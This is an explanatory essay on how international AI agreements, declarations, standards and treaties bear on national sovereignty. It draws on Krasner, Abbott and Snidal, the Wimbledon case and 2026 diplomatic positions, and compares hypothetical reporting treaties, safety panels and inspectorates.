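# International AI Agreements and National Sovereignty: Interoperable Rules, Shared Red Lines and the Limits of Compromise

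## What sovereignty and interoperability mean in AI policy

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are the declarations, technical standards and treaties by which governments try to manage a technology that a few companies build and most countries import. Governments want these agreements because a dangerous system in one country can cause harm in another. They also want to keep final authority over their own law, data and industry, which they usually call sovereignty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* entry defines the core meaning as supreme authority within a territory, but the meaning has varied over the centuries, including on how absolute that authority must be.

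A small state's hospitals might use a language model to take patient histories and give doctors a second opinion, while a company on another continent owns, trains and updates the model. The state's president might then have to decide whether to sign a treaty under which an international body would set safety limits for frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Whether signing would give sovereignty away depends on which kind of sovereignty is meant.

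Parts of this case already exist in Africa. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics by 2028 (Adegoke, *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, 2026). The programme starts in Rwanda, where the tools will help with clinical decisions, patient intake and referrals, and Kenya is a candidate for a later phase (Capital FM, *Rwanda Pioneers Africa's First AI Partnership with OpenAI and Gates Foundation*, 2026). Rwanda's part is still a trial in a little over 50 clinics (Associated Press, *Rwanda to test AI-powered technology in clinics*, 2026), so it is too early to call the country dependent. In March its government also signed a three-year memorandum on health, education and public services with Anthropic, another American developer (Pulse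 Uganda, *Rwanda signs deal with American AI company to improve hospitals, government services*, 2026).

A treaty is further off. In September 2026 Kenya's president, William Ruto, signed an appeal that the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). So far, its 22 signatories have only asked United Nations members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and check compliance with them.

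### Four senses of sovereignty, and two working terms

Stephen Krasner, a political scientist at Stanford University, distinguished four senses of sovereignty in his 1999 book *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* and restated three of them in *The Hole in the Whole* (2004). International legal sovereignty is recognition as a state by other states, which leaves a government free to enter into whatever agreements it chooses. Westphalian sovereignty is freedom from outside interference in a state's own institutions. The name comes from the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, though Krasner prefers to credit the Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel, who spelled out the doctrine a century later. Domestic sovereignty concerns the institutions that govern a country and how well they work. Interdependence sovereignty, which the 2004 article omits, is a government's ability to control the movement of goods, people,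 money and information across its borders.

The hospital case involves all four kinds of sovereignty. The country has international legal sovereignty, meaning other states recognise it, so the president can sign the treaty. If the treaty lets an international body rule on which models the hospitals may use, the country gives up some Westphalian sovereignty, though by consent. The health ministry's ability to tell good medical advice from bad, and to stop the bad, is a matter of domestic sovereignty. Each time a nurse types in a symptom and the text goes to a data centre abroad, the government's interdependence sovereignty is at stake.

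Krasner's main point is that the different senses of sovereignty have no necessary connection, in logic or in fact. Failed states keep their international recognition even though their governments control very little. Taiwan governs itself effectively but lost its recognition when other states transferred it to Beijing. Ukraine and Byelorussia had international recognition from 1945, but Moscow ran both until the Soviet Union collapsed. Non-interference has never been the norm either. Krasner cites a count by the political scientist John Owen of 198 forcible interventions to change another country's domestic regime between 1555 and 2000, and he regards such breaches as a permanent feature of the international system. Judging an AI treaty against complete sovereignty therefore means comparing it with something few states have had.

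For AI policy, two terms can replace Krasner's four senses of sovereignty. *Legal sovereignty* is a state's recognised right to make the final decision on law and policy in its territory and to enter into treaties. *Effective control* is a state's practical ability to bring about or prevent outcomes in its territory, whatever its legal rights. Legal sovereignty covers Krasner's international legal sense and the right to be free from outside interference that is central to his Westphalian sense. Effective control covers his domestic and interdependence senses. The fit is imperfect because a foreign power that meddles in a country's institutions breaches its Westphalian sovereignty but reduces only its effective control, leaving its legal right intact.

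The reduction also hides the difference between giving something up and having it taken, which matters to the people concerned. Elsewhere Krasner distinguishes conventions and contracts, through which rulers voluntarily compromise their own state's autonomy, from coercion and imposition. A freely signed treaty belongs with the conventions. A state that signs one bears a *sovereignty cost*, which is the freedom of decision it gives up when it accepts an international obligation or an outside authority.

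A state can gain legal sovereignty while losing some of its practical ability to govern AI. Suppose the president signs the treaty, which obliges every member to pass on reports of serious AI failures within three days and to follow the common body's rulings on whether a faulty model must come out of service. Two years later, a new government that campaigned on taking back control withdraws. The country regains the final decision on medical AI, so its legal sovereignty has grown, but it no longer receives the reports. When the model in its hospitals starts to misread a common drug interaction, the ministry learns of it from its own patients, weeks after the treaty's remaining members. The ministry has an undisputed right to switch the model off, but it has less information for deciding when to use that right. If the treaty body had been slow, or a rival state had captured it, the country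 might have lost very little by withdrawing, so the size of the loss has to be established empirically for each treaty.

### What governments mean by sovereign AI

"Sovereign AI" usually refers to policies meant to bring AI infrastructure, models or rules under national control. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a policy paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, Stauffacher (2026) distinguishes three claims within the term. Infrastructure sovereignty is national or regional control over computing power, data centres and cloud services. Capability sovereignty is the ambition to train frontier models at home. Regulatory sovereignty is the right to set national rules on deployment, data and content.

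A government can have any of these without the others. The state in the opening case could build a data centre in its capital and run the foreign company's model there. That would keep patient records in the country but would not help the state train a model. It could also pass a strict law on medical AI without having a data centre. Regulatory sovereignty is a claim to legal sovereignty, while infrastructure and capability are expensive claims to effective control. A minister who promises sovereign AI and buys servers has addressed the worry about an outage or a foreign subpoena, but the model on those servers may still work poorly in the local language. This matters in Rwanda, where about three quarters of people speak Kinyarwanda. Audace Niyonkuru, who runs the Rwandan AI company Digital Umuganda, told the Associated Press that tools that do not work in Kinyarwanda would be a serious barrier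 to care.

Official statements shift between these meanings. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) quotes a French government commission, which concluded that the country's lag in AI "undermines our sovereignty" and amounts to one-way dependence on others. This is a complaint about capability. The paper also quotes an Indian declaration that the country must have its own sovereign AI, and a definition favoured by Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used in such projects. Nvidia defines sovereign AI as a nation's capacity to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks, which evidently allows the country to rely on Nvidia's chips. Srivastava and Bullock distinguish sovereignty *over* AI, which states seek by asserting authority over companies and infrastructure, from sovereignty *through* AI,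 which they seek by using largely private systems to govern better. Rwanda's clinics are an example of the second, and a government in that position may have to rely on a company to look after its own citizens.

Stauffacher thinks infrastructure sovereignty is mostly about resilience and largely compatible with international coordination. He sees capability and regulatory sovereignty as the main obstacles to agreement, because a state racing to the frontier has less reason to accept safety limits from outside, and because differing national rules are themselves a form of fragmentation. This distinction is useful but somewhat understates the problems with infrastructure sovereignty. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) warn in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* that sovereign AI projects can become a vehicle for protectionism, split markets and leave governments with stranded investments. A national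 cloud programme that shuts out foreign suppliers can do all of that even if the country never trains a frontier model.

Tanner and colleagues treat AI sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies for widening a country's room to make its own decisions, with full self-sufficiency out of reach for almost everyone. They break AI into layers, from minerals and energy through chips and data to applications, and find that even the European Union's members, taken together, lead in every layer except computing hardware. (Their institutions, the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, take money from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, companies with an obvious stake in the conclusion that interdependence is unavoidable. The two institutions say that donors do not influence their findings, and the gap in European hardware is not in dispute.)

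### Interoperability and harmonisation

Diplomats also use "interoperability" to mean more than one thing. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. Technical interoperability links the infrastructure of different systems, services or platforms. Regulatory interoperability is deliberate overlap and consistency between rules, as when several countries write the same standard into their regulations. Its purposes include making trade easier and reducing the number of companies that shop for the most lenient jurisdiction. Faveri and colleagues see a need for both kinds because so many rules and standards now exist. Two datasets that Faveri helped to compile contain more than 200 American state and federal laws and regulations on AI, and more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects.

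In a footnote they add that harmonisation and interoperability are effectively the same concept, since each simplifies the landscape. That is about right for a company's compliance department, but the difference is central for a government worried about its sovereignty, so the terms need tighter definitions. *Harmonisation* means making national rules the same. *Regulatory interoperability* means arrangements that let one set of evidence or procedures satisfy several different national rulebooks. *Technical interoperability* means common formats and protocols that let AI systems from different suppliers work together or replace one another.

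Take a company that wants to sell a triage model, which sorts patients by urgency, in both Kenya and Singapore. If the two countries harmonise, both adopt one limit, say two missed emergencies in every hundred, and neither can tighten it alone without breaking the match. If they settle for regulatory interoperability, Kenya may insist on one in a hundred while Singapore accepts three, and both regulators read the answer off the same test report, because they have agreed how to run the test and how to set out the results. The company tests once and each state keeps its own limit. (Mutual recognition, by which each state accepts tests or certificates issued under the other's system, is a related device.)

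This requires countries to give up less sovereignty than harmonisation does, but they still give up some, because whoever designs the common test decides what it can detect. An English-language test could meet both regulators' paperwork requirements, but if Rwanda joined the arrangement later, it might learn almost nothing from the test about how the model performs in Kinyarwanda.

Technical interoperability affects effective control. If a hospital stores its records in a common format and reaches the model through a common interface, it can switch suppliers in a matter of weeks. If the hospital's systems depend on the supplier's own formats, the ministry keeps its legal right to ban the model but cannot use it in practice, because replacing the model would be too disruptive. Countries can easily have one kind of interoperability without the other. For example, two countries may fully accept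 each other's test reports while every clinic in both remains tied to one vendor.

### From declaration to treaty

International commitments on AI vary in how far they impose obligations. Lawyers distinguish between hard law and soft law. Faveri and colleagues use "hard law" for statutes and executive regulations, and "soft law" for standards, certifications, codes of conduct and principles. Between states, hard law chiefly means treaties.

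Declarations, such as the September appeal from Finland, are at the soft end of international agreements because they can't make anything mandatory. In the appeal, the leaders call on companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and on UN members to explore the new institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the appeal creates no agency, fixes no technical thresholds and sets up no compulsory testing, and that the United States, China, Britain and France are not among the listed signatories. Kenya therefore gave up almost no sovereignty by signing. Its gain was also modest, a public position that other governments, and Kenyans, can quote back at President Ruto.

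A standard is a document in which a technical body specifies how to do something, such as document a model or lay out an incident report. Nobody has to follow it until a legislature writes it into law or a health ministry writes it into a purchase contract. It then becomes binding within that country without a treaty. This makes standards attractive to governments wary of treaties, but it also makes who drafted them more important than it looks. *Without an Exit Plan, AI Partnerships Risk Becoming the New Tied Aid* (George, 2026) warns that AI partnerships can bind poorer countries to the donor's standards and suppliers. The recipient's parliament has not voted on a standard that arrives in an aid package.

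A treaty is legally binding, but no world police force exists to enforce it. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction, and a state that loses can still refuse to comply. Krasner writes that clear bodies of international law develop only where they are self-enforcing, meaning that the parties able to break a rule believe they would be worse off if they did.

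Suppose two states promise to report AI failures to each other, and one of them considers hiding an embarrassing failure. If the other finds out, it may stop sending its own reports, and the first state would lose years of warnings. The first state will keep its promise as long as the warnings, allowing for the chance of detection, are worth more to it than avoiding the embarrassment. If any of these factors changes, it may break the promise. For example, if it develops better testing of its own and no longer needs the warnings, it loses its reason to comply even though the treaty has not changed. Krasner argues that such arrangements last only while interests and capabilities stay aligned. Power also matters, because a large state can withstand retaliation that would hurt a small one.

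There are good reasons to doubt that this is the whole story. The European Court of Justice can fine member states that ignore its judgments, and they generally pay, although Krasner could reply that they consented to the court and stay in the EU because it suits them. National courts also enforce limits on what governments agree abroad. Kenya's five-year health deal with the United States, worth about $2.5 billion, provides for American access to Kenyan health information systems. As George recounts, opponents challenged the deal in Kenya's own courts, with no foreign tribunal involved. On 9 October 2026 the Court of Appeal allowed the government to go ahead for the time being, and a further hearing was due on 30 October.

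A treaty is binding in a definite but limited sense. A state that ratifies one takes on obligations to the other parties, and if it breaches them, those parties may lawfully respond, for instance by suspending their own obligations. Its own courts and legislators may also hold it to the treaty. Beyond that, compliance depends on the state's interests. A treaty is stronger than a declaration because it changes what other states may lawfully do about a breach, but how much stronger depends on whether they would actually do it.

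### Three approaches to AI rules in late 2026

The governments with the most weight in these negotiations start from very different rulebooks at home.

The European Union has one general AI law, the AI Act, which applies in all its member states. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, requires documentation and monitoring for high-risk systems, and leaves most others alone. Most of the high-risk requirements do not yet apply. Developers of general-purpose models face extra obligations if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure computation, because the Act presumes that such models carry systemic risk. Tanner and colleagues describe the European idea of digital sovereignty as choice and agency for society as a whole, combined with an ambition to write rules that companies follow worldwide, as happened with the Union's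 data protection law.

The United States has no general federal statute on frontier models. In January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, ending its reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and his replacement order made American dominance in AI the aim. Legislation has moved to the states. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 3 September 2026), the lead sponsors of what they consider the three strongest such state laws described recent reports of AI agents hacking companies as a warning shot. A foreign government that wants a promise from Washington therefore faces an administration averse to new constraints and state legislatures that cannot sign treaties.

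The Chinese government regulates AI service by service, with separate measures for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. Providers of public chatbots must register with the Cyberspace Administration of China and are responsible for what their systems produce. In this approach, sovereignty belongs to the state. Tanner and colleagues trace the idea to the "cyber sovereignty" policy that the government set out in a 2010 white paper, and to the internet controls that drove out or excluded Google, Facebook and Twitter. Chinese AI is more open abroad, since Chinese companies release several of their leading models with open weights that anyone can download, run and adapt. The state in the opening case could run such a model on its own servers, under its own law.

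Most countries write none of these rulebooks. In 2024, the United Nations' advisory body on AI found that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, were party to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance, a figure Stauffacher cites. These countries are now being included in the talks, but they still have little influence. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that within about six weeks that summer, the G7 group of rich democracies brought the heads of frontier AI companies to meet its leaders at Évian in France, and the UN convened all 193 of its members in Geneva for the first session of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

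## The argument that AI agreements erode sovereignty

Not every government outside the AI agreements is waiting for an invitation. Some object on principle, and their case has three premises:

1. Sovereignty includes the final say over the rules that apply in a state's own territory.
2. An international agreement that constrains a state moves part of that final say outside it.
3. Nothing the state receives in return makes good the loss.

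If all of this is true, every binding agreement on AI leaves its members less sovereign than before. A state can work out what it is giving up without deciding whether the benefits of cooperation make up for the loss.

Stated so broadly, the argument would also rule out the treaty under which countries deliver one another's mail, so a more careful opponent would start from what is unusual about AI. A treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals covers only those chemicals, but frontier models are general-purpose. An outside body with authority over them therefore acquires some authority over whatever people do with them, in schools, banks or the army. A government that signs cannot list what the country is giving up, because many of the uses do not exist yet. If the outside body also interprets the text, it will settle questions that nobody raised when parliament debated ratification. By the time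 voters want to leave, exporters and insurers may have arranged their business around membership, which would make leaving harder. In this version of the argument, a state may give up little sovereignty when it signs, but it loses control over how much it gives up later.

### What makes an agreement costly

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), by Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, offers a way to compare such costs by describing agreements along three dimensions. Obligation is how strongly a commitment legally binds the state. Precision is how exactly the text defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how much authority the parties give a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. Hard law is high on all three dimensions, and soft law is weaker on at least one. The dimensions can vary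 separately, so an agreement may be very precise without being legally binding.

In their usage, sovereignty costs range from a worse result on a single issue, to loss of authority over a whole field of policy, to interference in a state's relations with its own citizens or territory. The term covers bad outcomes as well as lost freedom of decision, but the same features of an agreement cause both.

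Obligation raises the sovereignty cost of an agreement because a state can no longer change its mind without consequences. Precision raises it by removing excuses. A government that has promised "appropriate steps" on AI safety can call almost anything appropriate, whereas one that has promised to report an incident within three days either does so or doesn't. Abbott and Snidal consider delegation the greatest source of unanticipated sovereignty costs. A government can read a treaty's definitions before signing, but not the judgments a tribunal will issue ten years later.

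The effect of vague treaty wording on sovereignty depends on who judges compliance. Vague wording protects a state that judges its own compliance. If an outside panel does so instead, vague wording lets the panel decide what the treaty means, so a government worried about sovereignty should want the text to be as precise as possible.

The drawbacks of international agreements are especially serious in national security, according to Abbott and Snidal. Rivals worry about unforeseen risks and about the other side gaining more from the deal, and even allies dislike giving up control of their own defence. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was a typical compromise. It bound the United States and the Soviet Union to exact limits, such as no more than 100 interceptor missiles at a site, but it gave no outside body any authority. The two governments took their disputes to a joint commission.

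AI is hard to place on this scale because a model that summarises patient notes may also be able to find security flaws in another country's software. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that whoever wins at "superintelligence", his preferred name for AI, wins outright. A government that believes this may treat even a common reporting form as a security concession.

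### Four agreements compared

The agreements in this table are hypothetical.

| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Sovereignty cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary common form for reporting AI incidents | None | High | None | Close to nothing |
| Treaty duty to tell other members of serious incidents within three days | High | High | Low | Small |
| Treaty duty to keep AI systems "adequately safe", with a panel that rules on complaints | High | Low | High | Substantial, and hard to estimate in advance |
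| Inspectorate that can enter data centres and halt large training runs | High | High at first | Very high | Very large |

The reporting form limits sovereignty very little because a ministry that dislikes it can use another. Under the notification treaty, a government can no longer keep a serious failure quiet. Disclosure may embarrass the government or one of its companies, but the government still decides what to do about the failure.

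A cautious government could underestimate how much control it is giving the safety panel, because "adequately safe" sounds milder than a numerical limit. Suppose a neighbouring state complains that a tutoring model licensed for the country's schools is unsafe for children. The panel has to decide what "adequately" means for a tutoring model, and it will cite that decision in the next case. After a few years the phrase may stand for a long list of tests that no parliament adopted. The government's own officials would still carry out each ruling, and the government could refuse, but refusing would breach the agreement.

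An inspectorate's officials would enter a building in the country and could order the engineers inside to stop work. Abbott and Snidal put this kind of interference with a state's own territory and citizens at the top of their scale. Negotiators would probably try to limit the power with a compute threshold, like the 10²⁵ FLOP line in the EU's AI Act. A state would then know which training runs are exposed, but an official would still have to judge when a run is dangerous enough to halt. The threshold would also go out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Members would have to reopen the treaty every few years or let somebody revise the number for them.

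The loss of sovereignty would also vary between members. The United States would give up the most, while a state with no large data centres would give up almost nothing today by accepting the inspectorate, because it has no training runs to halt.

### Who objects, and on what grounds

The American government makes the argument most bluntly. Its fullest statement is *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a speech that the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy gave in New Delhi in February. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios said, arguing that AI governance must be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people. He described the international efforts on offer as "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". He also claimed that policy focused on safety and speculative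 risks entrenches incumbents and isolates developing countries.

Most of the entries in the table above are neither symbolic nor a sacrifice of sovereignty. A duty to report incidents within three days, for example, would bind members and might prevent real harm, yet leave each in charge of its own rules. Kratsios offered no evidence that safety rules entrench incumbents, but they plausibly could, because the fixed cost of compliance is a bigger burden for small companies. However, a rule that applied only above a high compute threshold would mainly affect incumbents.

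At the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, he applied the same reasoning to the Council itself. Dialogue there "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", he said, according to News' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). He said the American people's representatives would legislate for Americans, and other governments should do the same for their own people. He also told the Council that nobody can govern technology they do not understand, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He wanted such bodies to share best practices that build domestic capacity. But national regulators can also lack understanding, and many know less about frontier models than an international body could, so this is a reason to build expertise before regulating at any level.

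The Indian Express reports that Trump sees no need for new AI-specific regulation in the United States. The federal government is therefore defending a final say over AI rules that it mostly chooses not to use. This is consistent, because the right to decide includes the right to do nothing, but it does little to reassure people in other countries. By Kratsios's own figures, more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States.

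Washington has also been more willing to cooperate than these speeches suggest. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said in June that officials were talking with allies about coordinated responses to certain security threats (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*, 2026). The United States endorsed the non-binding declaration at the Delhi summit, and Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) interprets the endorsement as a sign that it may support voluntary cooperation. In September it agreed with China on a channel for discussing serious AI security incidents (Hendrix, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*, 2026). None of these steps lets a third party make decisions for the United States, so Washington seems to object most to delegation.

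American officials use a looser idea of sovereignty when they discuss technology. *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (Helberg, 2026) argues that a country which builds its own AI from the ground up will stay a generation behind. Two days later, at a summit in Washington, Under Secretary Helberg said that sovereignty should be measured by the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, which he called "innovation sovereignty" (*US rejects global AI governance*, IANS, 2026). By that measure, a country can import most of its AI and still be sovereign, yet officials hold that it would lose its self-determination by joining a global regulator. The two views may be consistent, since buying a product is easier to reverse than submitting to an authority, but they also suit a government whose companies sell the technology.

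Russia has taken a similar position to Washington's. Its deputy representative told the same Council meeting that each state should set its controls on AI at the national level, according to Shang and Tan's (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*.

An older objection is that international agreements weaken democratic control, and people who favour strict AI rules can share it. In his 1999 essay *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?*, the political theorist Robert Dahl all but concluded that they cannot. Citizens struggle to control foreign policy even in established democracies, he argued, and would have still less control over bodies in which officials bargain with other officials. He wanted states to weigh this loss to democracy when deciding whether to join, not to stay out altogether.

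An AI treaty might weaken a parliament's control over its country's rules. A new parliamentary majority that dislikes a national AI law can repeal it. If the same rule is in a treaty, the majority has to persuade the other signatories to amend it, or withdraw from the treaty. Ministers will have negotiated the text, and parliament will probably have had a single yes-or-no vote. Defenders of international bodies point out that national regulators are unelected too, but a parliament can rewrite a national regulator's mandate by itself.

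The accountability objection also applies to soft agreements, and Abbott and Snidal's dimensions do not capture this. A minister can often sign a declaration or memorandum without asking parliament, so the least binding agreements may get the least scrutiny.

Developing states worry instead that international rules will lock in the lead of the countries already ahead. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries should not be "mere recipients of standards and norms" they had little part in shaping. The prime minister of Belize warned of dependence on "technologies and rules designed elsewhere". Both remarks are in The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*. Neither leader asked for AI to go unregulated. Belize's prime minister was warning about poorly governed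 AI, and Kayikwamba Wagner's objection would be much weaker if her country had a real part in drafting the rules.

Nigeria's vice president came closer to the American position. Hendrix quotes him refusing to surrender his country's technological future "to paranoia". A limit on training could do what he fears. Suppose a treaty bars any new training run above a certain size. Companies that have already built models that large could keep them and go on selling access, while a country that acquires the money and engineers in 2035 could not train its own. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly divides states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 from all others, and India has refused to join it for that reason.

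China's government makes the same complaint, but against the United States. dpa-AFX reported in *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* that China's ambassador told the Council "certain major Powers" were keeping their technological edge through monopoly. Both governments say they are protecting the same countries, but China wants more international governance as the remedy and the United States wants less.

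### Consent, national law and the way out

Lawyers' standard answer to the claim that treaties erode sovereignty comes from a 1923 ruling by the Permanent Court of International Justice, which held that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty." In 1921 Germany had refused to let the *Wimbledon*, a British steamship carrying munitions to Poland, through the Kiel Canal. The Treaty of Versailles had opened the canal to ships of all nations at peace with Germany. The German government argued that a treaty could not strip it of a sovereign right to stay neutral in the war between Poland and Soviet Russia. The court ruled against Germany, though it accepted that a treaty restricts how a state exercises its sovereign rights.

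On this view, sovereignty includes the power to make promises, so a state that could not bind itself would be less sovereign, much as a child has less legal freedom than an adult who can sign a contract. This shows that legal sovereignty survives a treaty, but the judges themselves acknowledged that the treaty imposed a restriction. The case is also a poor example of free consent, because Germany had signed the Treaty of Versailles under threat of invasion. A small state that accepts AI terms from a much stronger partner may not feel that it chose freely either.

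National law limits how far the final say can pass to an international body. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had failed to tell some fifty Mexicans on death row of their right to consular help, and it required American courts to review their cases. Four years later the US Supreme Court held, in *Medellín v. Texas*, that American courts could not directly enforce the ruling unless Congress passed a law allowing it. Texas then executed José Medellín, one of the prisoners. The United States was in breach of international law, which does not accept domestic law as an excuse, but American institutions had still made the final decision.

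Most AI agreements would take effect only through national governments. A panel's ruling on a tutoring model, for example, would change nothing in the classroom until a national ministry acted on it. The state would lose only the right to refuse without breaching the agreement. But a country that relies on its treaty partners for aid might not risk a breach.

Existing UN bodies on AI have even less power. In September 2025, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. *Kratsios On AI*, from the Lexington Institute, an American think tank, praised him for making clear that the UN would not dictate US AI policy. But the UN had set up a scientific panel and an annual dialogue, and neither can dictate policy to any country. Amandeep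 Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy, called the criticism a misrepresentation and said that regulation stays in "sovereign jurisdictions", according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*.

The Security Council is an exception because its decisions can bind every UN member. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 required all states to pass laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to non-state groups, though only the Council's fifteen members could vote on it. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France has argued that frontier AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. The United States could veto a similar resolution on AI, but Belize could not, and its only consent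 would be the consent it gave when it joined the UN.

A state can ratify a treaty but exempt itself from part of it by making a reservation. International law allows this unless the treaty forbids it or the exemption would defeat the treaty's purpose. When the United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it reserved the right to execute people for crimes committed before they were 18. Several European governments objected, but the United States remained a party. A state might likewise use a reservation to keep its national language rules out of an AI safety treaty. A treaty that relies on inspections could hardly allow reservations, because members would exempt their military data centres, which are the ones their rivals worry about most. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which does have inspectors, forbids reservations to its main articles for much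 the same reason.

The best reply to Dahl is that a state can withdraw, which returns the decision to its voters. The treaty needs to state this right, because international law presumes that a state cannot leave a treaty with no exit clause at will unless the parties intended otherwise or the treaty's nature implies a right to leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that justify leaving. North Korea used the clause in 2003. Leaving can also be slow and expensive. The United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union in June 2016 but did not leave until January 2020, after arguments over what would replace the arrangements that companies and people relied on. Abbott and Snidal also argue that the right to withdraw reduces sovereignty costs but that states become enmeshed in agreements.

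Withdrawal also restores more sovereignty under some agreements than others. A state that leaves the notification treaty can keep its next failure secret. A state that leaves the inspectorate may resume training once its notice period ends, but it cannot recover the months it lost while competitors kept working or take back what inspectors learned about its models and security.

Under the voluntary form, the final say stays with the state. The notification treaty moves a small part of it abroad, on terms the state could read in advance. The safety panel is acceptable by the same test only if its drafters replace "adequately safe" with a precise standard, leave national authorities to carry out its rulings, require parliamentary approval for new rules and set a short notice period. Without these precautions, critics can fairly object that nobody can foresee how much authority the state would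 give up. The inspectorate moves part of the final say outside the state for as long as the state is a member. Consent makes this transfer lawful and withdrawal can end it, but it is still significant, so a government that signs should expect something substantial in return.

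## The argument that cooperation strengthens sovereignty

Supporters of AI agreements argue that a state can gain sovereignty by giving up some freedom of decision. In their view, a right to decide is valuable largely because the decisions affect what happens in the country, so effective control is part of what makes sovereignty worth having. Some of the harm that AI can do in a country depends on conduct elsewhere, such as how carefully a foreign company tests its models. An agreement can change that conduct, because other governments may restrain their companies if the state restrains its own. The state ends up more sovereign if the control it gains outweighs the freedom it gives up.

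Any step in this argument can fail. A government may value the final say for its own sake, or face harms that arise mostly at home. Its partners may break their promises. The argument therefore supports only some agreements, and anyone who recommends a particular treaty still has to show that the argument applies to it.

### From the *Wimbledon* to sovereignty bargains

The legal part of the argument goes back to the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923), which called treaty-making an attribute of sovereignty. The judges answered Germany's argument about neutrality with the example of the Suez Canal. Turkey, the territorial sovereign, had agreed in 1888 that the canal would stay open in wartime even to its own enemies, and nobody thought that letting other countries' warships through had compromised Turkish neutrality.

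The judges also gave sovereignty some protection. Because the treaty limited Germany's rights over its own canal, they accepted that a court should read the clause narrowly where its meaning was in doubt, though not against its plain words. Three of the twelve judges dissented (International Court of Justice, *Series A*). One of them, the German judge Schücking (1923), wanted a reading that limited Germany's sovereignty as little as possible. However, a government that signs an AI treaty should not count on a narrow reading. In a 2009 dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over navigation on a river, the International Court of Justice refused to read a treaty narrowly just because it limited a state's sovereignty.

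States that could not make treaties provide some support for the 1923 remark. The United Nations' *Law of Treaties* (1952), a document of the commission that helps codify international law, notes that protected states usually could not make treaties and that the protecting state signed for them. But a power can be a mark of sovereignty even if using it leaves the holder with less. A farmer's right to sell a field shows that she owns it, but she no longer owns it after the sale. *Clinching the Concept of Sovereignty*, a later paper on the case, similarly describes the judgment as getting around the tension between international rules and state sovereignty.

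Hans Blix, a Swedish lawyer who later ran the International Atomic Energy Agency, wrote in a 1970 book that taking on treaty duties expresses a state's sovereignty, but also that such duties "nibble at" it while leaving most of the state's freedom intact. Perez (1996), in *Who Killed Sovereignty*, quotes both passages while reviewing a book by the political scientists Michael Ross Fowler and Julie Marie Bunck. They contrast a "chunk" theory, on which a state has sovereignty in full or not at all, with a "basket" theory, on which sovereignty is a collection of separate rights and duties. The idea that an agreement can increase a state's sovereignty makes sense only on the basket theory, because sovereignty has no degrees on the chunk theory.

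The American legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that few states can still get what they want by keeping others at a distance, because security and trade depend on a web of agreements. They concluded that sovereignty, for most states, consists largely of being a member in good standing of the bodies that manage those agreements. In their account, states usually break promises because the text is ambiguous or their officials lack the means to comply, so other members should offer information, technical help and persuasion before considering sanctions. If the Chayeses are right, an AI treaty could achieve a good deal without an inspectorate.

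Perez, who also reviews this book, thinks good standing explains only part of international life. He objects that the theory strengthens transnational elites and barely addresses whether citizens control the bodies their governments join. His test case is North Korea, which was then trying to acquire nuclear weapons. He argues that describing the response to it required both the language of managing a difficult member and the older language of breach. North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty seven years later supports him, because losing good standing is a weak threat to a government that wants little from the other members.

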